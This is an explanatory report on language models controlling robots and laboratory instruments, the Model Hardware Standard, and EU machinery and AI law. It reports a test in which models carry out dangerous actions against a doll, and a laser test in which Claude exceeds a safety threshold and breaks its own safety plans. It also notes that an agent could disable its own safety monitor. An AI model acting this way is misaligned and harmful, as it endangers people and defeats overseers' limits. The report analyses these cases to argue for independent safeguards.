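Newer models have overtaken those in the July study. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that roboticists were struck by Astra's ability to give the exact positions that the gripper should move to. Earlier general models had mostly given high-level instructions for a specialised robotics model to carry out, but Astra works without one.

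Astra's skill is uneven. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report on Astra's first weeks, describes trials in which it put a red block into a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice in 20 attempts. The second task depends on fine control of contact and force, like the peg task that the scripts failed.

Astra has also outperformed scripts it wrote itself. In a test by the data company Toloka, a two-armed robot had to pick the right object out of three and put it in the right container (Toropov, 2026, *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*). Astra's control code succeeded in 30% of 20 scenes, because nobody can anticipate every odd shape, and it failed with clamps nearly every time. When Astra watched the camera and steered the arms itself, it succeeded in 90%, though it needed some adjustments for its slowness and each attempt cost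 about $5.

The clearest measure of progress is a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which models operate real two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and that GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, succeeded in 41.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, neither of which any model had done before. All 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt had failed.

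Language models have also become better at controlling humanoids, at least in simulation. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on the same 29-joint humanoid that none of the July models could get to stand up. On each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and succeeded in 43.

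Every model walked the humanoid robot to its goal in every navigation episode. Navigation is a different test from standing up from the floor, and the result depends heavily on the software between the model and the joints. In 90 attempts at household chores, the models put five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine.

Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, carried out with Andon Labs, tested whether models could write the software for a small drone to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs split the job into five parts and set a baseline for each, using solutions its staff had developed with coding agents. Claude Fable 5's average runs reached the baseline on three parts, and its best runs on four. It could not do the fifth, which was to turn video into an accurate map of the building. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the baseline software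 did, but it couldn't get from room to room, and in one flight it steered into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

Language models that operate robots have improved less in speed than in skill. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (数智前线, 2026), a Chinese account of GPT-6 Astra's effect on the robotics industry, cites a test in which each of the model's decisions took 18.56 seconds. Putting a pen into a pen holder took four hours and cost $55. The article puts the cycle time for loading parts on a BMW production line at 37 seconds, enough time for Astra to make about two decisions per part. An attempt to have Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walking, at 50 commands a second, ended after five seconds because the model could not keep up.

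Supervision suits a slow model better. When Astra only checked the movements that a VLA proposed, the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83%, according to 数智前线. In July, supervisors had helped only on tasks that the VLA could not do alone, so supervision probably helps when the starting success rate is low, as it was here.

### Any connected robot as a tool

In the September 2026 essay *Robot-Use Agents*, the MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola considers what follows if this progress continues. He argues that a language model can use a robot the way it uses a calculator or a web browser. Every robot with an internet connection then becomes a possible tool for any capable model.

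Isola expects general AI models to change how fast intelligence spreads to robots more than how good any one robot is. At present, a company usually fits each type of robot with its own specially trained model, which runs on the machine. This is slow and expensive, and it means that giving a robot AI is always a deliberate choice. A general model in a data centre is not tied to any type of robot, and the computers it needs already exist. The robot needs no new motors, sensors or processors, only software that sends out sensor readings and accepts commands, which an ordinary update could provide. Isola concedes that language models still control robots far less well than dedicated systems do.

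Project Fetch supports the argument about connection. In 2025 the first obstacle was connecting a computer to an unfamiliar robot, and by 2026 a model could do that and three other tasks in under ten minutes. Besides an internet connection, an agent needs the manufacturer to expose the robot's commands and somebody to give it permission to use them.

Isola says the remaining limits are delay and unreliability, and suspects that both can be overcome. But Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need its own smaller model in case the connection failed. In *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, O'Shei (2026) considers dependence on a remote data centre unacceptable in industry. O'Shei also cites the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake's point that companies working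 on factory floors collect site-specific data that general datasets cannot reproduce.

Developers differ in how much they invest in specialised robotics models. OpenAI has disbanded its robotics team and moved the researchers to other groups (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). An Nvidia study offers some support for that decision. In simulation, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts, against 51.0% for specialised robotics models. Google DeepMind still develops specialised models. Tsui and colleagues describe its Gemini Robotics system as a vision-language model paired with a smaller action model that can run on the robot itself, which partly answers Shen's objection. A related model, Gemini Robotics-ER, extends Gemini 2.0 with a better understanding of space and time.

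The objections about delay and reliability are strong for commercial work, since a factory has no use for an arm that succeeds two times in five. They offer less reassurance about safety, because a harmful action may need to succeed only once, and it may not matter if it takes an hour. Isola adds in a footnote that the loop between robot and model would presumably require the user's permission but could also be open to hacking.

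Models can't be relied on to refuse dangerous instructions either. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which the evaluation company Robocurve gave models control of a real two-armed robot and told them to do dangerous things with a doll and household objects. It used five instructions, each repeated 20 times. GPT-6 Astra attempted 97% of these tasks, and 62% of those attempts succeeded, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20% and completed 34%. MolmoAct2, a specialised robotics model, refused none and completed only 6%, because it lacked the skill for the rest.

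## A shared standard for laboratory and factory instruments

One team in Project Fetch spent a whole morning failing to connect a computer to a robot. A laboratory can have the same problem with every instrument it buys, because manufacturers supply their own software and few devices exchange data with other companies' devices. In *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026), Arco Bast, a scientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, says that connecting the devices for a complicated experiment takes weeks.

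Anthropic and Janelia, part of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), developed the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) to shorten that work. They opened it on 27 August 2026 as a research preview for laboratories and manufacturers that apply for access. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* that the standard works with any company's language model.

The standard grew out of Bast's microscope software, which keeps the current state of every device in an area of the computer's memory that any program can read. *Model Hardware Standard*, an analysis of the partners' accounts by the IT company noze, reports that another Janelia scientist, Virginie Ruetten, used to start seven vendors' programs in a fixed order to run one microscope. With the shared memory, adding a camera takes minutes instead of days.

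### One driver for each device

A driver is software that translates between a computer and hardware. An MHS driver accepts two basic commands, "read" and "write". For the incubator described earlier, a read command would return the temperature and a write command would set a new target. The driver also announces the device on the network in a standard format, so an agent can find the instruments present without anyone listing them first.

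Laboratories already had standards for connecting instruments. One of them, SiLA 2, dates from 2018, and its developers still maintain it. In noze's view, MHS adds a description of each device, written for a language model to read, that includes the physical constraints and safety limits.

Much of that information has never been in software. The weight of a robot arm, for example, may appear only in a paper manual, and a machine's quirks only in a technician's memory. With MHS, the user writes these facts into the driver as notes in ordinary language, or an agent interviews the user about the equipment. The driver then turns the notes into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The file could also record that an incubator takes an hour to warm up, which a bare tool description might omit. But the file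 depends on what the user remembers to include, and a wrong number in the notes could become a wrong safety limit.

An agent can send commands through MCP, a command line, or code files, which are programs that call the drivers directly. A single line can start several devices.

The command names "read" and "write" are a poor guide to risk. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, points out that a "read" command may start a measurement that uses up material or exposes a specimen. A laboratory that required approval only for "write" commands would let its agent start such measurements without approval.

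### Why the driver has to enforce the limits

A laboratory could simply tell the agent what not to do. In *I Gave Claude a Laser*, a small test that used MCP without MHS, an experimental physicist connected Claude Opus 4.5 to a cheap laser diode, a power supply and a light meter. Such a diode glows weakly at low current and emits a bright beam above a threshold current. The physicist told Claude to estimate the threshold without crossing it.

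Claude crossed the threshold in nearly every run. A warning that the beam could injure people's eyes made no difference. When the physicist asked it to write a safety plan first, Claude wrote sensible plans and then broke them, once by jumping straight to 50 milliamps, about four times the threshold. An instruction in capital letters to put safety first appeared to work only because Claude had left the voltage at zero, so the diode could not light. Claude raised the current setting to 2.2 amps without asking why nothing was changing.

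The only real success came after the physicist supplied the likely range of the threshold, the right voltage and an exact light level at which to stop. Even exact numbers were unreliable, as the agent crossed the threshold three times in another run with the same stopping level. Anyone relying on the prompt alone would have had no backup. The physicist concludes that an agent needs either precise limits, which only someone who almost knows the answer can write, or external limits such as hardware interlocks (devices that block an unsafe operation). The test covered one model and few runs, and newer models may follow instructions better.

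QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), a quantum computing company's account of its own trial, describes MHS's bounds, interlocks and emergency stops as working at the hardware interface, independently of the model. Ruetten gives the example of a laser that the agent cannot accidentally turn up far enough to bleach her sample.

Factory robots can have another layer of safety beneath the MHS limits. *Testing Agentic Physical AI on UR Cobots*, from the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots, describes giving plain-language instructions to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent found four robot arms on the network, set them up and had them pass objects to each other. The arms' existing safety system remained in control throughout, while the MHS limits could stop the agent before that system had to act. The demonstration shows that the arrangement can work, but the company does not report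 a success rate or the number of attempts.

The standard's early users are also working on how to stop several machines at once. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* describes a software library, supported by Amazon Web Services, that lets an agent trigger an emergency stop for every robot on its network. That would help if the agent noticed a problem first, but a person standing next to a moving arm would still want a separate physical button.

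### Scripts that run without the agent

The agent can write a script in advance, as the models in the robot tests did, to control instruments that work faster than a language model can respond or to run experiments that last all night. Anthropic explains that in MHS the script is a code file that chains driver commands together.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude repeatedly moved a part of a laser setup and checked through a camera where the beam had gone, until it understood the effect. It then wrote a fixed script that aligned the laser with a single command. noze finds the same pattern in all the published pilots, in which the agent does the expensive reasoning once and leaves a program that people can read and keep. noze considers this the most solid part of the pilots.

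With a script, a supervisor can inspect the whole sequence, correct it and run the same version every time, instead of approving dozens of small actions. But the supervisor needs to understand both the code and the machine, and nobody reconsiders each step once the script starts.

Inspection also comes late. An agent may run hundreds of bad scripts on the real equipment before it produces a good one, and a person is unlikely to read them all.

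### QuEra's laser

QuEra builds quantum computers that use lasers to control individual atoms. According to noze, the laser in its trial has to hold its frequency to roughly one part in a trillion. A feedback system called the "lock" keeps it there, but vibration or a blocked beam can break the lock. The laser may then settle at a wrong frequency and still look stable. To recover, someone has to sweep a coarse control past the false settings, fine-tune the laser, and check the result against an absolute reference. When the lock broke at night, an expert had to drive in to do this.

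Four specialists had earlier written a recovery script. QuEra (2026) reported in a press release that the work took two to three weeks, whereas noze, drawing on the accounts published with Anthropic's announcement, reported that it took several months.

QuEra then gave the problem to Claude, on a test setup worth about $700,000. Four instances of the model shared the work. One proposed an improvement, another wrote it into the script, a third ran the script on the laser and a fourth studied the log. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times overnight. Claude replaced the old fixed sequence with a decision tree, which reads the instruments first and adjusts only the controls relevant to the fault it finds.

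| Method | Successful recoveries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert by hand | No figure published | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Specialists' script | 58% | About 150 seconds |
| Claude's script | 99.3% (695 of 700) | 0.9 to 14 seconds |

The 700 trials covered seven kinds of disturbance, with 100 trials of each, and the script received no information about which one had occurred. QuEra traces all five failures to a condition of the test rig. In each case, the script correctly reported that it had not recovered the lock, which matters because a false report of success could spoil a long calculation.

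The 99.3% is an average over faults that QuEra chose and caused in equal numbers, so the rate in ordinary use could differ. During the pilot, people were walking around the laboratory and the laser lost its frequency 43 times on its own. The script restored it every time. That is encouraging, but a script that failed one time in twenty would still have about an 11% chance of correcting all 43 faults. The next step is to use the script on QuEra's working machines.

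No language model takes part when the script runs, so the result comes from a program rather than an agent. QuEra also had Claude tune twelve settings that determine how steadily the laser holds its frequency. With the agent in the loop, the remaining frequency noise fell by a factor of five. Before the tuning, the lock dropped 1.6 times an hour, a rate that would give about 30 drops in 19 hours. It did not drop during a 19-hour test afterwards.

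QuEra checked the tuning with an instrument that the agent could not influence, which gives much better evidence than the agent's own measurements. Claude's settings were as good as an experienced specialist's on most frequencies. They also suppressed a source of noise that the specialist had missed because it did not show up on the instruments people normally watch during tuning. Claude improved the signal it was targeting about tenfold.

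QuEra says its engineers reviewed every step, yet much of the work ran unattended at night. Both can be true if the engineers reviewed each stage of the project rather than each trial. In that case, the limits on the equipment were the main protection overnight. Claude also often waited for confirmation before an action it rated as slightly risky, and some experiments stood idle all night because nobody was there to answer. The team preferred this to an agent that took too many risks. According to noze, Claude could not diagnose physical faults, and QuEra's laser expert had to steer it away from several plausible mistakes.

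### Foam at Genentech

The same weakness caused trouble at the biotechnology company Genentech, where researchers used MHS for a standard test of how much protein a sample contains. The test needs a liquid handler (a machine that measures and moves small volumes of liquid), a robot arm and a plate reader, which measures many small samples on one plate.

Claude did much of this well. It tried different speeds for moving liquids, compared the results with an expert's work, and settled on values that Genentech's specialists considered reasonable. When the machine failed to pick up a disposable tip, Claude recovered without help.

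Bubbles formed in a thick protein solution and caused the machine's level sensors to return an error, which Claude took for a software fault. It retried in the same sample with different settings. Retrying is a good response to many software errors, but here it stirred the liquid and made more foam. The researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that Claude should move to a clean sample and mix less. Claude applied the advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson went into a set of reusable instructions.

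Presumably, all of Claude's commands were within the machine's limits. No range check would have caught the mistake, because each attempt was an ordinary movement of liquid and only the repetition did harm. A person who knew what foam looks like could see the problem at once.

### Carnegie Mellon's six faults

An agent at Carnegie Mellon University ran experiments to measure how an effect changes with the dose of a substance. The equipment was spread across three computers with incompatible software. The plate reader had no programming interface, so its driver used the on-screen controls meant for people. Anthropic states that MHS does not yet support hardware without a programming interface, but a team can evidently work around this sometimes, with enough effort.

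The team wrote the drivers and the software to coordinate them in about eight hours, while a typical vendor's installation takes several weeks. Experiments then ran about three times as fast as before. The speed-up applies to one type of experiment, so it is weak evidence of how much time other laboratories would save.

Before the main experiment, the researchers created six faults: a missing plate, a plate turned the wrong way, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device that did not respond and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. noze calls this a small sample and the only published evidence from the pilots on safe behaviour. All six were equipment faults, so they did not test what happens when every device is ready but the agent's instruction is wrong, which was Genentech's problem.

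### Who decides on the next experiment

After the first run, the agent at Carnegie Mellon judged the results too poor to use, discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration and repeated the experiment on a fresh plate. No person took part in these decisions. The researchers had designed the workflow to allow this, and an expert would probably have done the same. But *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* distinguishes three powers that the agent used at once: to judge a measurement, to use up materials and to change the experiment. A laboratory might want to grant only the first. The published account does not explain who set the boundaries or when the agent would have had to ask permission.

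At a University of Washington laboratory, an agent monitors a machine that copies DNA, recognises from the readings when the process has gone far enough, and asks the researcher whether to stop. In Anthropic's shorter description, the agent halts the procedure at the right moment, which leaves out the researcher's decision. The laboratory server in *From Prompts to Protocols* is stricter than either version because it asks for approval before each change.

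Descriptions of autonomous systems can leave out human work. At Tetsuwan Scientific, which runs an automated biology laboratory, a camera detected bubbles in a tube. In Anthropic's account, the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. Tetsuwan adds that the system messaged a person, who carried the samples to the centrifuge and back. As in Project Vend, the system used a chat message to get a person to do what no machine could.

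Tetsuwan also found that an experiment can go wrong while the machines work correctly. It measured more than 9,000 small transfers of liquid to test their precision, and about a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates. No device had exceeded a limit, so an agent that only watched for errors would have missed the problem, and people had to redesign the measurements.

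Zihao Song, the doctoral student behind the Washington project, estimates that designing a protein on a computer can cost about one cent, while testing it costs roughly $100 and takes a week of labour. A researcher with a thousand designs will not want to confirm every step, so there is pressure to remove approvals. The essay proposes approving a procedure and a budget of materials in advance, and requiring a person to decide whether the agent may depart from them. That seems more workable than constant confirmation, provided the laboratory has decided beforehand what counts as a departure, because a change that is routine in one study, such as halving a concentration, might ruin the comparison in another.

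Approval by the researcher who wants the experiment is different from screening, in which someone else checks whether its materials or purpose are dangerous. Anthropic's announcement describes no such screening. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon removed the hazard themselves by using a coloured dye instead of a drug. Device limits can't screen for danger, because a liquid handler makes the same movements with a harmless liquid as with a toxic one.

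### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic plans to develop further safety evaluations with its partners during the preview. It is also working on a "physical safety roadmap", which should strengthen its rules against misuse and their enforcement. It intends to make the standard open source after the preview and to publish the preview's findings as guidance. The announcement gives no dates for these plans.

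On 29 August, noze found no official public code, text of the standard, licence, written security model or tests for checking whether a driver complies. Manufacturers are building support anyway. One of them, MBF Bioscience, is writing a driver for software that runs laser-scanning microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories. The legal position may also change as the standard spreads. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that a file limiting a robot arm's speed could count as a safety component under European law.

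The lack of a published specification matters most for the limits. QuEra describes them as independent of the model, which the laser diode test suggests an agent needs. But QuEra's press release, Universal Robots and Strands Agents all describe agents as operating within the limits "by default". Defaults can usually be changed, and until Anthropic publishes the specification, outsiders cannot check who can change this one or whether an agent with access to the code files could.

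## European law on machines whose safety depends on AI

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements for the design of machinery. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006, and includes, for the first time, rules for safety parts that use machine learning.

The Regulation defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, that have a drive system and are joined for a specific application. A factory's robot arm clearly qualifies. The Regulation excludes weapons, machines built for the military or police, most household appliances, and machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". That last exclusion probably covers a rig that physicists build for one project, but not a liquid handler that its maker sells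 to laboratories generally.

A company can take on a manufacturer's duties without selling anything, either by building a machine for its own use or by making a "substantial modification" to one. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change that the original manufacturer did not plan and that adds enough risk to require, for example, a new guard and changes to the safety controls. Isola expects ordinary software updates to open many robots to AI agents. If a factory makes such a change itself and then needs an interlocked fence around the robot, it has to assess the robot's safety again.

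### Safety functions and outside assessment

A safety function carries out a protective measure that removes or reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A light curtain that stops a press when a hand breaks one of its beams has a safety function, but the motor that drives the press does not, even though it supplies the dangerous force.

A safety component is a part or piece of software that a manufacturer intends for a safety function and sells separately. Its failure would endanger people, but the machine could run without it.

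For most machinery, the manufacturer checks its own product and declares that it complies. The Regulation lists exceptions in two groups, Part A and Part B. Part B includes chainsaws, some metal presses and "logic units to ensure safety functions". Their manufacturers may still do their own checks if they follow harmonised standards (technical standards the EU officially recognises) that cover every relevant requirement. Manufacturers of Part A products always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

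Two of the six entries in Part A of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) concern AI. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to carry out a safety function. The other covers machines with such systems built in, but the outside assessment then applies only to those systems. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, give the reason that dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity could make harm more likely and more severe.

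These entries apply only to systems that are "self-evolving" and have a safety function. An agent that decides which plate a robot arm picks up needs no notified body under these entries, however it learns, as long as something else keeps people safe. If the same agent watches a camera and decides when to stop the arm for a passer-by, it has a safety function, and whether the entries cover it depends on what "self-evolving" means.

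### Whether a model with fixed weights is "self-evolving"

The Regulation does not define the term. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, change during training and normally stay fixed afterwards, so on a narrow reading the model has finished evolving by the time anyone uses it.

Some of the wording supports the narrow reading. Manufacturers must consider hazards that could arise from a machine's "intended evolution" over its life, and the rules on control systems mention a machine's "learning phase". *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) interprets the law as aimed at autonomy and self-learning, and gives the example of a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles as it encounters more of them. Mahler expected these concepts to be easy to understand technically, but specialists still disagree about them.

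The testing company Intertek (2025) takes the broad view that a network trained before sale and then frozen still counts. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *UK machinery legislation*, likewise expects any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions to need a notified body. Intertek sells AI testing, so it would gain from this interpretation, but its argument has substance because a network remains just as opaque and dependent on its training data after training stops.

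Recital 55 exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute" certain automated functions. A conventional speed controller meets both conditions. A frozen language model is arguably incapable of learning, but nobody programmed its behaviour step by step, so the recital does not clearly exempt it. A narrow reading that excludes frozen models fits the word "self-evolving" better, while a broad reading that includes them better fits the reasons for outside assessment.

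Even with fixed weights, an agent that keeps notes, rewrites its own scripts or remembers earlier attempts can also change its behaviour a great deal in a week of use. In the robot dog tests, models improved in a corridor after a few practice runs although nobody retrained them. An agent with that kind of memory could count as self-evolving even on the narrow reading. A model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and no memory between tasks is harder to classify.

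The European Commission, the EU's executive, is preparing a guide to the Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the guide's editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions. The guide will not be binding, as the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm. The minutes also record that member states warned, in a discussion of seat belts, that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

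Manufacturers' industry associations asked for more time in a *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), citing the risk that people would interpret the new rules differently. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which strongly opposes the request, the associations want outside assessment of AI safety parts to start at least 24 months after the Commission finishes its guidance on the subject. The EU amended the Regulation in July 2026 but kept the January 2027 date.

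Technical standards are also incomplete. In April the European Commission was finishing a review of about 670 existing standards and planned to mark those that do not cover the new requirements, including the requirements on AI. A manufacturer can keep a valid certificate issued under the old directive until it expires, but may need a supplementary certificate for the AI part.

### Whether a speed limit in a file counts

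TNW argues that a Model Hardware Standard file limiting a robot arm's speed performs a safety function, and that in high-risk categories the manufacturer's own declaration would no longer be enough. Whether these claims hold depends on what the limit protects, who supplies the file and whether the limit can change through machine learning.

The limit serves a safety function if it is there to stop the arm from injuring someone and nothing else would. If it only stops the arm from spilling a sample, it probably does not, because the Regulation is mainly about people's safety. Universal Robots' arms fall between these cases because their own safety system remains in control when an agent uses them, so the failure of an additional limit in a file might add little risk.

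The file must also reach the market separately to be a safety component. A vendor that publishes it as part of its business could meet this condition even if it charges nothing. A laboratory that writes a file for its own arm would not meet it, although the file could still affect the safety of the whole machine. The safety component is more likely to be the driver software that enforces the limit, while the file supplies the number. The European Union separately requires manufacturers to identify safety-critical data and protect it against accidental or deliberate corruption.

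A fixed speed limit does not learn, so it should not fall under the AI entries in Part A, even if a language model helped to write it. It would count as ordinary safety software. If it also counts as a "logic unit", Part B would apply, and the manufacturer could assess it without a notified body by following suitable standards. TNW is right that the author of such a file may have written a safety component, but an AI agent's involvement does not by itself make outside assessment compulsory.

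The Regulation is stricter about later changes to the limit. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation. Letting an agent raise the arm's speed limit by editing the file would be hard to reconcile with that rule, even if the limit applied "by default".

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, including some that serve as safety components in other products. Mahler notes that whether machinery law requires a notified body also affects whether the AI Act applies. Until July 2026, a manufacturer of such a machine had to meet all the requirements of both laws.

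With effect from 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly. The Commission must now write the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents, into the Machinery Regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, describes the change as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time.

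| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety parts |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in other products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

For up to a year and a half, notified bodies may have to assess AI safety parts without the detailed requirements the Commission has yet to write. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act once the EU has recognised them. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but the result depends on what the Commission writes.

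The amendment also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to a recital, systems meant only for automation, convenience or better performance have no such function. The definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. An agent that only runs a machine therefore seems to have no safety function, but it could easily qualify as a safety component if the machine is a heavy robot.

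### Functional safety and its failure rates

The Machinery Regulation does not set a maximum failure rate. Engineers take such figures from standards for functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system responding correctly. The basic standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines four safety integrity levels. A function needs a higher level if the harm it prevents is more serious or more likely.

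For safety functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year, each level has a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to do its job.

| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | About 11 years |
| 2 | From 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | About 114 years |
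| 3 | From 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | About 1,140 years |
| 4 | From 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | About 11,400 years |

Suppose an agent attempts a task once an hour and fails 0.7% of the time, about as often as QuEra's laser script failed in its trials.

- The agent fails 0.007 × 1 = 7 × 10⁻³ times an hour, or about once every six days.
- The ceiling for level 1 is 10⁻⁵ failures an hour.
- The agent's rate is 7 × 10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 700 times that ceiling.

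The rate is only an illustration, because QuEra's script had no safety function and its failures left a laser at the wrong frequency without hurting anyone. Most agent failures are also harmless, such as a dropped block or an unfinished task. But this agent would get below the level 1 ceiling only if fewer than one in 700 of its failures were dangerous.

Showing that dangerous failures are this rare takes a great deal of testing. If they occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a test without failures must last until that probability falls to 5%:

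e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

Showing that the rate of dangerous failures is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for level 2, would take about 3 million hours of testing without such a failure. One robot would need 342 years, and a thousand robots about four months. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

Language models also change faster than such a test can run. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, and evidence about the old model would not automatically apply to the new one. Collecting 3 million hours in two months would take roughly 2,000 robots working day and night. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but the robots would all run the same model, so an unusual scene that made one robot fail could make them all fail.

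IEC 61508 applies its numerical bands to random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. Software does not wear out, so the standard controls mistakes in it through strict methods for specifying, writing and testing the code. These methods are hard to apply to a language model because no engineer wrote its behaviour in a form that others can check line by line. The factor of 700 therefore gives a sense of scale but is not a way to certify an agent.

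### A simple system for the limits

The practical solution is to let the agent run the task and have a simple, separate system enforce the limits. A speed monitor, for example, can cut power to a robot arm's motors if the arm moves faster than 0.25 metres per second. The monitor has few parts and few possible states, so engineers can work through how each part might fail and add a second channel as a backup.

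In the worst case, every failure of the agent in the example is a command to move dangerously fast. A working monitor blocks these commands. If the monitor breaks unnoticed, the next such command arrives about six days later on average, so the rate of dangerous movements is roughly the rate at which the monitor breaks. With a level 2 monitor, that rate is below 10⁻⁶ an hour, even though the agent fails thousands of times as often.

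This works only if the two systems are separate. An agent that can change the monitor's settings could disable the monitor and then send the dangerous command, and a fault in a shared computer could affect both systems at once. Several European Union requirements support this separation. Connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. The stop control must take priority over the start controls, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times.

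A conventional monitor also has a legal advantage. If it keeps people safe, the manufacturer doesn't have to show that the language model does, and the AI entries in Part A don't cover the safety system.

### Limits that cannot judge context

The main objection to a simple monitor is that it measures speed, force or position, but takes no account of what the robot is holding or why. A force that is harmless from a padded gripper can be dangerous when the gripper holds a knife. In the RoboHarm test, models used a real robot to do dangerous things to a doll, and a slow stabbing movement could stay within a speed limit. At Genentech, the liquid handler made foam, though its movements were probably all within its limits.

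Engineers can set the limits for the worst case, so that the arm always moves as if it held a knife beside a person. This is safer, but may be too slow for a factory to accept. A fence or a light curtain helps only where people don't have to work beside the robot.

A second AI model could judge the context and stop the arm when it detects a blade near a hand. Unlike the simple monitor, this model would use machine learning to perform a safety function, so on the broad reading a notified body would have to assess it, and its developer would have to show that it rarely misses a hand.

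Engineers can reduce the danger by allowing the second model to slow or stop the arm but never to raise the fixed limits. Those limits would then still provide basic protection if the model made a mistake. If the fixed limits already made the robot safe enough, the manufacturer could argue that the second model had no safety function. That argument would be hard to make for a robot that handles knives beside people, because the fixed limits alone do not make it safe enough.

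## Official guidance on AI in industrial control systems

A failure in a power grid, a waterworks or a chemical plant can harm people who live kilometres away. The main official document on AI in such places is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which offers advice that companies are not required to follow. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

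The guidance is for companies that own and run critical infrastructure. It covers conventional machine learning, language models and AI agents. BP contributed to it, as did several companies that sell security products, including Cisco and Palo Alto Networks.

### How a plant is controlled

An industrial control system might keep a water tank three-quarters full. A sensor measures the level, and a programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer, opens or closes the inlet valve as needed. In the control room, an operator watches the level on a screen and can change the target. Another computer stores months of readings, which office staff use to plan maintenance.

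The agencies describe such plants with the Purdue model, a widely used scheme that numbers the layers from the machinery upwards.

| Layer | What it contains | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1: Local controllers | Computers that regulate one process or production line | Small pre-trained models that detect faults, balance loads or hold a safe state |
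| 2: Local supervision | Operator screens and the control system for one process or line | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Production management and stored readings | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
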